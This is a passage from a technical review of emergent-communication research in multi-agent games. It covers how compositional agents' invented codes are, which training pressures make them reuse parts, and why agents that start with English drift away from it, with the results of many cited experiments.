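No run with low scores on both posdis and topographic similarity did well on the rare value, but several runs with high scores also failed. The researchers therefore reversed the earlier conclusion and called compositionality necessary but not sufficient.

There is good evidence that a compositional language isn't enough for agents to handle new combinations. When Auersperger and Pecina gave the original type of listener a fixed, perfectly regular language, it still got only 44% of the pairs with the rare value right, while the modified type got 100%.

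The evidence that compositionality is necessary is weaker. The modified networks differ from the originals in both their ability to generalise and the languages they develop, so we can't tell which of these affected the results. The errors also suggest that the agents had a rule for combining words and struggled mainly because they hadn't learned a separate word for 0, the rare value. They usually got the common value in each pair right and replaced 0 with the same wrong value, whatever it appeared with. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge the objection that one or two examples may be too few for a network to learn a new value.

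In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), compositionality and accuracy also rose together. With two agents sharing the observations, 54% of runs produced a compositional code, and average accuracy on held-out cases was 79.3%. With four agents, all 80 runs produced one, and accuracy was 98.3%. Here too, adding agents may have improved accuracy in ways other than making the codes more compositional.

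### Synonyms and free word order

Another reply is that compositional codes can score low on these measures. Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, point out that human languages are compositional without being regular. English has synonyms ("loves" and "adores"), words with several meanings ("bank"), and forms that merge two meanings ("went" combines "go" with the past tense). Basque allows several word orders for the same sentence. This variation lowers the scores.

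A single synonym can show the effect. Suppose code A gets a second word for red, 2, which the speaker uses only for the red square. The messages are now 00, 21, 10 and 11. The first symbol still gives the colour and the second the shape, so a listener that knows both words for red can still recover both. But the red circle and the red square now differ in both symbols, so topographic similarity falls from 1 to 0.71.

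Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), describes the experiment in full. The speaker had to convey simple sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood" in messages of up to six letters. The subject, verb and object each had 25 options. Conklin and Smith measured four kinds of variation: synonyms, letters with several meanings, free word order and the mixing of roles within one part of the message. On their scale, 0 is perfectly regular and 1 is random.

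| Network size | Random new sentences | New sentences chosen to be unlike training | Average variation | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 98% | 73% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 98% | 82% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Large | 98% | 81% | 0.69 | 0.14 |

Larger networks developed more variable languages but didn't generalise significantly better or worse. Early in training, more regular languages generalised better, but this link faded once the languages were regular enough for the task. That would explain why Chaabouni and colleagues, who looked only at agents that had finished learning, found so little evidence of a link.

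Conklin and Smith treat success with new sentences as the sign that a language is compositional, so their results can't also show that success requires compositionality. Their better evidence comes from the messages themselves. Even in the small network's run with the freest word order, verbs tended to come at the start, subjects in the middle and objects at the end.

*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) supports them with different evidence. It describes a search for the smallest meaningful units in a range of emergent languages. These units tended to have a single meaning each, as expected of a compositional language, but this tendency had no obvious connection with topographic similarity.

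The measures also predict generalization poorly with images. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, compared emergent languages with disentangled representations, in which each number in a list is supposed to track one property of an image. They trained both kinds of model to reconstruct unlabelled pictures. They then trained linear models on a few hundred labelled examples to read off properties such as shape and position, and tested them on pictures with new combinations of properties. Increasing the pressure to disentangle made the results worse, and neither the disentanglement scores nor topographic similarity predicted the results well.

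The emergent-language models did best, especially when labels were scarce. But the linear models did poorly on the messages themselves and well on the listener's internal representation after it had read them, so the useful structure was easy to find only once the listener had decoded the message. The test was also fairly easy, since the training data could draw on a random tenth of the pictures, and many test pictures would have had near neighbours there, such as the same shape in almost the same place.

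### A rule without a word for each part

Whether agents need a compositional language depends on how strictly one defines compositionality. Kharitonov and Baroni require each symbol to stand for one element regardless of the symbols around it. The standard definition only requires a message's meaning to be some function of its parts and their arrangement, and they note that even their entangled language would meet it.

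The code in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) falls between these definitions. Two language models from different providers played a referential game with strings of letters as objects. The models' weights stayed fixed, but after scored rounds a separate optimiser for each model rewrote that model's instructions. One game had room for each letter to have its own block of symbols, and there the models developed a shared code built from such blocks, which carried over to objects they hadn't played with.

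In the other game there wasn't room. Objects had three letters with six possible values each, and messages had eight binary symbols. Three separate blocks would need nine. But there are only 216 objects and 256 messages, so the sender can treat the letters as digits in base six and send the resulting number in binary. If the digits are 2, 4 and 5, the number is

2 × 36 + 4 × 6 + 5 = 101

which is 01100101 in binary. Changing the middle digit to 5 gives 107, or 01101011, which changes three symbols at once. Every symbol except the last depends on more than one letter, and the last shows only whether the third digit is odd or even. Yet anyone who knows the rule can work out the message for an object they have never seen.

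At first the models performed near chance in this game. Some runs succeeded after Anand and colleagues penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's view and optimised the sender before the receiver. These runs show that agents can describe new combinations without a separate word for each concept, as long as they share a rule that covers those combinations. Requiring each symbol to have one fixed meaning is therefore too strict, but requiring only that some rule exists is almost the same as requiring that the agents succeed. The runs don't show that agents would invent a number system from nothing, because language models have met number systems in their training text.

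### Why newcomers benefit

Compositional codes have their clearest advantage when a new agent has to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues took speakers from pairs that generalised well, froze them and trained new listeners from scratch. When the new listener was the same type of network as the old one, the compositionality measure posdis correlated at 0.87 with how fast the listener learned and at 0.80 with how well it understood messages about new objects. The correlations were weaker for a smaller network (0.71 and 0.55) and for a different type of network (0.35 and 0.50). With messages of 12 symbols, they were weaker still or absent.

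Compositionality predicted generalisation for new listeners but not for the original ones, probably because the original listener learned while the speaker's code was still developing, so each could adapt to the other's quirks. A new listener has to learn a code that is already fixed. These results are only correlations, but Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment supports a causal link for the ordinary task, because their listener learned the compositional language about four times as fast as the entangled one.

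According to the review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), people, small networks trained from scratch and the language model GPT-3 all learned a language better, and generalised better from it, when it was more structured.

### Crowded scenes and unfamiliar things

A code that covers every new combination can still fail on scenes with more objects than any in training. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* distinguishes these scenes from new combinations, where the number of attributes stays the same. For example, "red square" is enough for a picture with one object, but it can't distinguish a picture of a red square and a blue circle from one of a red square and a green triangle. Agents trained on pictures with a single object became less accurate when the test pictures had two. Their accuracy improved when the speaker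 could test a draft message on its own listening network and revise it before sending.

*Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) goes further and tests agents on new kinds of objects and new numbers. The speaker sees a picture of objects, alone or in rectangular arrays, and sends a message of up to eight characters from an eight-character alphabet. The listener then chooses among four pictures. A practice round with feedback introduces new objects and larger numbers, and the test adds more of both without feedback. Ten pairs of people took a shorter version and had notebooks to work out a code in advance.

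| Players | All test questions | New object | New number | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 84% | 73% | 69% |
| Convolutional network, trained throughout | 72% | 56% | 69% | 38% |
| Convolutional network, code frozen after pretraining | 66% | 58% | 38% | 62% |
| Vision-language transformer | 65% | 47% | 50% | 31% |

People did better overall, but the scores in the last column are imprecise. The percentages are consistent with 45 questions that had a new object, 26 that had a new number and only 13 that had both, so one answer changes a score in that column by almost eight points. The people also knew how to count before they started.

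Someone with a number system can write a new, larger number with digits they already have, as a compositional code would allow, but no rule for combining words supplies a name for an unfamiliar object. Some of the human pairs had reserved spare codes for things they hadn't seen yet. Cooper and Cooper acknowledge that a network might also find the right picture by picking the unfamiliar candidate or crudely matching pixels, so a high score wouldn't prove that its code was compositional.

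## Which pressures make agents reuse the parts of their language?

Chaabouni and colleagues found that new listeners learn a compositional code faster, but two agents that only ever play each other gain nothing from this. Researchers have therefore looked for changes to training that make reusable parts benefit the agents.

### Teaching the language to newcomers

Iterated learning comes from research on how human languages evolved. Each generation learns the language from the one before, and whatever is hard to learn tends to get lost on the way. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, adapted the idea to a referential game with 64 objects, each with two attributes of eight values. Every generation goes through the same steps:

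1. Both agents start again with random weights.
2. The new speaker trains briefly on pairs of objects and messages that the previous speaker produced.
3. The new listener practises briefly with the new speaker.
4. The two play the game together and both learn from the reward.
5. The speaker names the objects, and these pairs become the lessons for the next generation.

In the classic version of iterated learning, new learners see only a small sample of the language. Ren and colleagues mainly limit training time instead. They found that a speaker learning an unstructured language goes through a stage in which its messages are more structured than the ones it is copying. If training stops at that stage, the language gains some structure in each generation.

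A new speaker that trains briefly on code B from the world of four objects will probably learn the first symbol quickly, because it goes with the colour in all four examples. The second symbol follows no simple rule, so the speaker may still be guessing at it when training ends. It then has to settle on a use for that symbol during the game, and may end up using it for shape. The game also discourages the easiest language to learn, which has one message for everything, because agents that used it would lose.

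To test whether this helps with new combinations, the researchers held back 8, 16 or 32 of the 64 objects. The table shows how often the listener picked the target when it was a held-back object.

| Agents that start again each generation | 8 held back | 16 held back | 32 held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Listener only | 9.4% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Speaker only | 59.8% | 28.0% | 21.0% |
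| Both | 84.7% | 75.5% | 55.8% |

All of them scored at least 94% on the objects they had trained on. Replacing both agents clearly worked best, but even then the listener got barely more than half of the new objects right when training covered only half of the world.

The method also depends on how long the speaker's lessons last. With 100 rounds of lessons, the speaker learned almost nothing from its predecessor, and after 70 generations the average reward was 0.29 and topographic similarity was 0.20. With 2,000 rounds, these figures were 0.95 and 0.94. With 8,000 rounds, the reward was still 0.95, but topographic similarity fell to 0.84 because a speaker with enough time also copies its predecessor's irregularities.

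These objects were lists of attributes. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) reports that topographic similarity also rose over the generations when agents saw images, while ordinary pairs of agents never developed a compositional language. But iterated learning didn't work for every way of presenting the input, and each result comes from a single run.

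### Replacing only the listener

A speaker that has to teach its language repeatedly might settle on one that is easy to teach. Li and Bowling tested this idea in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* by giving a speaker a new listener every 6,000 training steps, for a total of 50 listeners. For comparison, other speakers kept the same listener for all 300,000 steps.

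Pairs of agents succeeded about 97% of the time, both with and without new listeners. Over 1,000 runs of each, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 on average with new listeners and fell to 0.51 without them. New listeners also learned the resulting languages faster. In one of the better runs, every colour had its own first symbol, and the second symbol gave the shape.

The explanation may have more to do with exploration, and less with teaching, than the name suggests. When a new listener arrives, success drops to 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five candidates. The speaker then receives little reward, so its bonus for varied behaviour counts for more, and it starts trying other messages. Li and Bowling think this lets it abandon old habits. When they halved the bonus, the speaker explored too little for new listeners to have a visible effect.

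Li and Bowling trained and tested their agents on the same 32 objects, so their experiment doesn't show whether new listeners help with new combinations. The table above gives some reason to doubt that they do. When Ren and colleagues replaced only the listener, the agents' languages became more structured, but the agents did no better on held-back objects than pairs that stayed together.

### Stopping the listener from memorising

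Rita, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, looked more closely at what the listener contributes. They proved that the training loss in a reconstruction game has two parts:

L = H(X | M) + E[ D( p(x | m) ‖ q(x | m) ) ]

The information part, H(X | M), measures how uncertain someone who knows exactly how the speaker uses messages would still be about the object X after seeing the message M. In the co-adaptation part, p(x | m) is the probability that the speaker meant object x by message m, q(x | m) is the probability the listener assigns to x given m, and D is the KL divergence between p and q. This part is zero when the listener interprets every message exactly as the speaker uses it. Similar splits hold for referential games.

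Suppose a speaker sends the same message for the red square and the blue circle, equally often, and the listener assigns a probability of 20% to the red square and 80% to the blue circle. The loss is 0.916. The information part is 0.693, which no listener could remove because the message is ambiguous. The co-adaptation part is the other 0.223, which would disappear if the listener assigned 50% to each object.

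Rita and colleagues then trained agents on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each described by six attributes with ten possible values. The information part soon fell to almost zero for both familiar and new objects, so the speaker was giving different objects different messages. The co-adaptation part kept falling for familiar objects but grew for new ones, because the listener was memorising what the training messages meant and the speaker was adapting its language to that listener.

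When the researchers removed the co-adaptation part from the speaker's loss, so that the speaker no longer adapted to the listener, accuracy on new objects fell by about 15 percentage points. The speaker needs pressure from a listener that has not memorised its messages. The researchers therefore gave the speaker a fresh listener after every update and trained each listener only until its accuracy stopped improving on a separate set of objects.

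| Training of the listener | Accuracy on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, as usual | 58% | 0.22 |
| Continuous, with weight decay and no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 |
| Fresh after each update, stopped early | 95% | 0.39 |

Weight decay keeps a network's weights small, and layer normalisation rescales the signals inside it. Changing these two settings in the listener gave much of the benefit without the need to train a new listener each time. Similar changes to the speaker helped much less.

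Rita and colleagues measured accuracy by training another listener on the finished language and stopping its training early, so the improvement means that the language itself had become easier to generalise from, not just that the listeners were better. However, the scores are averages over single attributes. If errors were independent, the listener would get all six attributes right for about 74% of new objects with the best method and 4% with the usual one.

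This experiment also bears on Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that compositionality hardly predicted success with new objects. When Rita and colleagues varied how long each listener trained, topographic similarity and accuracy rose and fell together. Pairs trained in the usual way covered only a small part of that range, at the end where listeners memorise, which would make any relationship between the two measures hard to see.

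The remedy also worked on photographs, especially with little training data. It raised accuracy on new faces from 39% to 69% when agents trained on 1% of a collection of celebrity faces, and raised accuracy from 51% to 64% when they trained on 1% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But the gains no longer came with higher topographic similarity, and a new face isn't necessarily a new combination of familiar concepts.

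### Small networks

Listeners that forget or are short-lived can't hold a large codebook, and neither can a network that is too small. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with five shapes in five colours. A codebook needs 25 entries, while a compositional code needs only ten words, so limited memory favours the compositional code. But a tight limit on message length can favour the codebook, because five binary symbols are enough to number 25 objects, whereas separate words for shape and colour take three symbols each, or six in total.

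One experiment used a world of a million objects, each with six attributes of ten possible values, and messages of 19 to 25 binary symbols. Telling a million objects apart takes at least 20 symbols, and 24 are enough to give each attribute its own block of four. The smallest networks solved the task only when messages were long enough to give each attribute a separate block, while large networks solved it whenever messages were long enough to tell all the objects apart.

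Resnick and colleagues also expected very large networks to memorise the training objects and develop codes without reusable parts, but they found no evidence of this and left the question open. Their results therefore show that a small network needs a code with parts, but not that shrinking a network improves its code. Conklin and Smith's larger networks had more irregular languages than their smaller ones but handled new sentences about as well, which also suggests that size alone does little harm.

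Resnick and colleagues regard the tiny vocabulary and missing memory in Task and Talk as two ways of reducing capacity. If so, a limit on the dialogue helped in that case, and a smaller network wouldn't necessarily have done the same.

### Noise

*Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) begins with a proof that agents can't arrive at a compositional language from the data alone. In code B, for example, the second symbol stands for "red square or blue circle". If we count that as a property, code B is compositional, with one symbol for colour and one for this odd property. An agent that sees the four objects equally often can't tell from their frequencies that shape is the natural property and this one isn't. Something else has to favour shape, such as the networks, the loss or the way the objects look.

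Kuciński and colleagues then proved that noise can give codes like A an advantage over codes like B if agents get credit for partly correct answers. Suppose the channel flips each symbol with 10% probability. In code A, one flipped symbol makes one attribute wrong. In code B, flipping only the first symbol turns a red circle into a blue square, so both attributes are wrong.

| What the channel flips | Probability | Wrong attributes, code A | Wrong attributes, code B |
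|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| First symbol only | 9% | 1 | 2 |
| Second symbol only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Both symbols | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Code A therefore loses less to noise. The theorem covers any number of attributes, as long as each attribute has as many values as the alphabet has symbols, each message has one symbol per attribute, and each object has its own message. Under these conditions, the compositional languages are exactly the ones with the lowest loss.

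Noise favours code A only if the agents get partial credit. If they were rewarded only for getting both attributes right, both codes would succeed 81% of the time. Task and Talk gave no partial credit. The designer's choice of attributes also matters, because a loss that counted mistakes about colour and about "red square or blue circle" would make code B the better one. Noise therefore makes agents give separate symbols to the properties that the loss already counts separately, whether or not those properties are natural.

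In experiments, the speaker saw computer-generated pictures of simple objects in four shapes and four colours, and the listener had to name both attributes. Some noise made the languages more compositional, but only within a range that depended on the network and the pictures. With an alphabet of five symbols, the theorem would allow the channel to corrupt up to 80% of the symbols sent, but it assumes an ideal listener, while a real one has to learn the code from the corrupted messages.

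### Describing sets instead of single objects

A speaker that describes one picture can use any detail that sets it apart, such as the brightness of the corner pixels. If the speaker has to describe several pictures at once, it needs to find something they have in common, and they probably don't share a detail like that.

In 2021 Mu and Goodman had agents play such a game. As Carmeli and colleagues describe it, the speaker might see red triangles of various sizes among other objects and must send a message that picks out all of them. The messages matched the descriptions of the sets with a score of up to 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But that score treats each message as a unit, so a codebook that assigns a message to each set could also score well.

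Carmeli and colleagues used sets to teach single concepts before combinations. In their method, Composition through Decomposition, the speaker has a codebook of learned vectors, one for each word. (The codebook in Task and Talk listed whole objects instead.) In the first stage, the speaker sees 20 targets that share one concept, such as being blue, and learns to send the word whose vector is nearest to their average. In the second stage, it describes targets that share several concepts by sending several of these words. The listener has to find one matching picture among 21. The test used only combinations that were absent from training.

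The table shows accuracy on these combinations. For comparison, it includes agents trained only on combinations, with either the same codebook or Gumbel-softmax.

| Input | Gumbel-softmax, combinations only | Codebook, combinations only | Codebook, single concepts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 99% | 25% | 100% |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 23% | 26% | 99% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 36% | 41% | 81% |
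| Photographs of everyday objects | 44% | 63% | 65% |
| QR codes that encode five attributes | 77% | 98% | 95% |

The results for shapes and digits are strong, though agents did better on digits (89%) without the second stage of training. For lists of attributes, the jump from 25% to 100% mostly shows that the codebook trains badly without the first stage, since agents using Gumbel-softmax reached 99% anyway. But the Gumbel-softmax agents' words matched single attributes poorly, while the codebook words matched them perfectly.

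Using sets rather than single targets seems to have tied words to concepts. When the researchers reduced the number of targets in the first stage from two to one, accuracy on the lists of attributes hardly changed, but the match between words and concepts fell almost to chance.

The first stage didn't help with QR codes, in which similar objects don't look alike. Agents did very well on new codes, but in one case changing "ceramic" to "leather" changed all five symbols of the message. The agents were probably describing the pattern of squares.

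On photographs, the gain was only two percentage points. Carmeli and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to a change in the photographs, which showed one object in the first stage and two or three in the second. When the second stage used one target instead of 20, accuracy on photographs rose from 65% to 92%, but the share of words that matched their concepts fell from 64% to 36%. Agents can use many details to identify a single photograph without naming what it shows.

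The method also relies heavily on human categories. People's labels determined which pictures went together, the codebook had as many words as there were concepts, and each message had as many words as the combination had concepts. Carmeli and colleagues say the next step is for agents to find the basic concepts without this help.

### Larger groups

In Li and Bowling's experiment, giving a speaker more listeners did not make its language more regular. When one speaker addressed ten listeners who were replaced one at a time, topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56, below the 0.59 they got by replacing a single listener. Nine of the ten listeners already understood the speaker when a newcomer arrived, so success dropped only to about 82% and there was little pressure on the speaker to change its language. Replacing all ten at once brought topographic similarity back to 0.59.

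Differences between agents may matter more than how many there are. Rita and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that learned at different speeds developed more structured languages. But differences in experience among Li and Bowling's ten listeners did not help.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* shows that agents' roles also matter. Every message was a single symbol. The agents took turns speaking and listening, used the same internal representations for both, and as listeners also learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. In a comparison group, half the agents only spoke and half only listened. The table gives the results for groups of ten agents that had to identify one of ten celebrity faces.

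| Group | Success | Chance that two agents use the same symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles, with imitation | 97% | 83% |
| Both roles, no imitation | 99% | 68% |
| Fixed roles, with imitation | 86% | 19% |
| Fixed roles, no imitation | 89% | 14% |

When roles were fixed, speakers relied on different symbols from the list of 100, so listeners could learn every speaker's vocabulary without mixing them up. Agents that both listen and speak benefit from reusing the words they have just heard.

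In another game with photographs, group size made almost no difference to how often two agents used the same symbol, which was 91% of the time in groups of 10 and 92% in groups of 100 and 1,000. Their success rate fell from 99% to 96% as groups grew. In a game with colours, newcomers needed about 10,000 rounds to learn the least uniform languages and fewer than 5,000 to learn the most uniform ones, which also had fewer words.

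Agents can share a vocabulary that has no reusable parts. Messages of one symbol have no parts to combine, and the symbols for faces covered bundles of features. One symbol went with smiling, young, blond people, and another with older men with grey hair. Agents with these symbols would have no obvious way to describe a smiling man with grey hair.

### Adjusting the message when the scene gets harder

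All these pressures act during training. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, the speaker instead revises its messages after training, when it faces a harder scene. It tests drafts on its own listening network, which it trained by playing the game against itself before meeting its partner. To revise a draft, it adjusts its message network by gradient descent for up to 300 steps.

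Adapting the speaker helped most when the wrong candidates closely resembled the target. Accuracy rose from 44% to 71% on ImageNet photographs that all showed the same kind of thing, and from 50% to 67% on similar photographs of everyday scenes. It rose from 48% to 59% on pictures of two digits, after training on pictures of one. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the adapting speaker could see the wrong candidates and the others couldn't. A version that adapted to the test pictures in general, rather than to the candidates in each round, still reached 69% on ImageNet.

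Too many adjustment steps made accuracy fall again. The speaker's own listening network only approximates its partner, so the speaker can end up with a message that this network interprets correctly but the listener does not. This is similar to the memorising that Rita and colleagues found. Adjustment is also slow, increasing the time per message from 0.15 to 44 milliseconds with digits.

The best messages were often longer than any in training. For digits, for example, they had ten symbols instead of four. Because the partner doesn't change, the extra symbols can help only if the partner can already make some sense of them. That hints at reuse, but the accuracy figures don't show that any symbol kept its meaning.

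### From attribute lists to photographs

The next table compares the training pressures by kind of input. Percentages refer to new combinations unless otherwise noted, and a dash means none of the experiments above covers the case.

| Pressure | Lists of attributes | Drawn or generated pictures, digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated learning | 14% → 85% with 8 of 64 objects held back | More structure, in one run | — |
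| New listeners for one speaker | More structure; new combinations not tested | — | — |
| Listeners that stop training early | 58% → 95% per attribute | — | Faces: 39% → 69% on new images |
| Small networks | Smallest ones need room for separate parts | — | — |
| Noise | Proof for ideal agents | More structure at some noise levels | — |
| Single concepts first, taught with sets | 25% → 100% | Shapes: 26% → 99%; digits: 41% → 81% | 63% → 65% |
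| Agents that both speak and listen | — | — | More agreement; single symbols only |

The games differ in how many of the objects the agents trained on and in what counts as a correct answer, so the percentages can't be used to rank the pressures. For example, agents trained on less than 1% of the objects in the test of early stopping, while iterated learning did best when they trained on seven-eighths.

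The smallest gain came from the only test of new combinations in photographs. In lists of attributes, the designer has already separated colour from shape, and agents only have to keep them separate. In a photograph, agents have to find the parts first, and of these pressures, only the sets that people sorted by concept show them which parts to look for.

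## Why do agents that start with English drift away from it?

English already has words for horses, hats and the colour red, so agents that start with it don't have to find these categories for themselves. Researchers usually first use supervised training to teach each agent to imitate human sentences, then let the agents practise a task together for reward. The practice makes them better at the task but tends to make their English worse, a problem called language drift.

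An early case comes from GuessWhat?!, a game about finding an object in a photograph. One network asks questions, a second answers them, and a third guesses the object. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas, 2017) trained all three together. Their success rate rose from 42% after supervised training to 83%, close to the 84% that people achieve. But human judges agreed with the answers only 59% of the time, and the questions became repetitive and hard to interpret. Deleting repetitive questions before the guesser could read them raised agreement to 68% and lowered the success rate to 81%.

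As with invented codes, the reward doesn't favour one successful code over another, so starting with English only gives English a head start.

### English in the middle of a translation

Drift is easier to measure in translation because people have already written correct English translations to compare against. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game for two translation agents. The first turns a French image caption into English, and the second turns that English into German. Each agent had learned to translate its language pair from transcribed talks before the game began.

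During the game, the second translator learned from the correct German captions. The first learned by REINFORCE, and its reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German. Neither saw the correct English, which the researchers kept for testing. The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much a translation's words and short phrases overlap with those of a human translation. The last four rows of the table are averages over three runs.

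| What changed during the game | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded only for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an image-matching reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training both translators on the German alone raised the German score by eight points and cut the English score by more than half. The second translator gained about six of those points by itself while the first stayed fixed, so most of the improvement didn't require drift. The agents with the best-preserved English also produced the best German, so drift wasn't necessary for success in this game. The extra rewards probably helped by narrowing the first translator's trial-and-error search among sequences drawn from a vocabulary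 of about 20,000 word pieces.

One of the drifted translators wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose English version contained "child", although no training text had linked the two words. For a child sitting on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second translator turned this into perfect German. "Punk" was therefore still tied to children for these two agents, but their use of the word no longer agreed with English.

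### Why fluent English may still be wrong

The language-model reward was meant to keep the messages English. Lee and colleagues trained a separate language model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and added its verdict to the first translator's reward:

R = log p(German | message) + β · log p(message)

This has the same weakness as Havrylov and Titov's penalty. The language model has no access to the French, so it can't distinguish a correct translation from some other well-formed sentence. The researchers illustrate this with a speaker that sends "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. If the partner has learned this code, both terms of the reward can be high.

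The trained agents did something milder. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the translator trained with the language-model reward wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is nearly fluent but leaves out the colour. With this reward, the translator reproduced 72% of determiners, such as "the", compared with 57% under unconstrained training, but only 21% of adjectives, compared with 32%.

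The image-matching reward addresses this gap. A separate network, trained to match captions with photographs, scores how well the message fits the photograph that the French caption describes. With both extra rewards, the agents again described the jacket as black, and the share of adjectives rose to 33%. The researchers found no swaps like "punk" in these agents' messages.

The rise in the English score from 21.63 to 23.65 is weak evidence by itself, because scores varied by almost as much between runs. However, the image reward also helped with three other language models, by a little over one point each time. Training the language model on image captions instead of Wikipedia mattered at least as much, bringing the English score to 25.05 without any image reward. The image reward did little without a language model, presumably because a jumble of the right words can match a picture well.

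### Drift in grammar, meaning and use

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish three kinds of drift. Their agents played a referential game with clip-art scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. The speaker had learned to write captions for single pictures, then had to help a listener tell the target from one other picture.

**Structural drift** affects grammar. A speaker retrained on reward produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A language model can detect this drift because it gives such messages a very low probability.

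**Semantic drift** changes the literal meanings of words, as when a speaker used "tree" to mean the ground. Detecting it requires either a model that also takes the picture as input or human captions to compare with the message.

**Pragmatic drift** is a gap between what a sentence conveys to a person and what it conveys to the trained partner. In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which one was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The two agents had apparently given the sentence an extra meaning, such as a yellow hat or darker pixels.

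In that experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target, so every message was grammatical and true. When the reward adjusted the speaker's choice of caption but neither agent's image network, the speaker succeeded with its partner 88% of the time and with people 92% of the time. When the reward also adjusted both image networks, success with the partner rose to 96%, but success with people fell slightly to 88%, a drop that no test of the sentences alone would have detected.

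### What people could understand

The most direct test of whether agents still use English is to give their messages to people. Lazaridou and colleagues had people use the messages to choose between two similar pictures, and collected 400 choices for each speaker. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Speaker | Success with its own trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone, with no English | 98% | 50% |
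| Captioner, no training on reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner retrained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning and game learned together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioner with a reranker | 83% | 86% |

Retraining the captioner on reward made it better with its partner but worse with people. The KL penalty, which discourages departures from the original captioner, recovered less than half of the performance lost with people. Every speaker whose captioning network changed during the game did worse with people than a captioner that had never played.

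The reranker did better because it left the captioner alone. The frozen captioner proposes 20 captions for the target, and a second network chooses one by the score

score(s) = p(target | s, both pictures) · p(s | target)

The speaker scores each caption by multiplying its estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the caption by how likely the captioner was to write it. Suppose the captioner gives "Jenny is smiling" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny is wearing a hat" 0.4. If Jenny smiles in both pictures, the first caption gives the listener a 50% chance of picking the target and scores 0.30. If the second gives the listener a 90% chance, it scores 0.36, so the speaker chooses it. The reward trains only the estimate of the listener, so it can't change which sentences the captioner writes for a picture.

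This works only if one of the 20 captions is useful. The captioner is never given the other picture, so its captions may omit the one detail that matters. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to do poorly with a general language model, whose samples may have little to do with the task.

The researchers also tried training a listener on human captions and then freezing it while the speakers learned. With this listener, the accuracy of the speaker with the KL penalty rose from 69% to 75% when it played with people, but the speaker that learned captioning and the game together did slightly worse. A frozen listener can't learn a private meaning, but a speaker can still exploit its mistakes.

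Freezing the listener doesn't protect the speaker's grammar if short messages are rewarded. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker to summarise a passage for a frozen listener, which then answered a question about the passage. With a penalty on length, the speaker dropped function words, as in a telegram. When the penalty instead depended on how improbable the summary was according to the listener, the grammar changed little. The researchers had hoped that practice would improve the speaker's grammar, as it might a child's, but none of the versions they tried improved it.

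### Human examples before practice

If agents need both human examples and practice, the order matters. Some researchers had hoped to let agents invent a language first and then translate it into English. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues compared the two orders in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020). They used two games, one with English captions and one with an artificial compositional language, and measured how well a listener understood new messages in that language. In both games, listeners did best when agents learned from all the examples before any practice.

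They give three reasons. Inventing a working code is hard because of the joint exploration problem. The invented code is usually unlike the target language, and later lessons correct it only piece by piece.

A made-up case with four colours shows the third problem. Suppose the agents practise first and settle on a code that never fails but matches words to the wrong colours. They then see human examples for red and blue only.

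| Colour | After practice | After practice, then lessons | After lessons, then practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | "blue" | "red" | "red" |
| Blue | "green" | "blue" | "blue" |
| Green | "yellow" | "yellow" | "green" or "yellow" |
| Yellow | "red" | "red" | the other one |

In the third column, "red" covers both red and yellow, so the code no longer works. In the last column, the lessons fix two words, so during practice the agents only have to give the other two colours different names. The code works, but the agents can't learn from reward alone which of the two remaining words means green in English.

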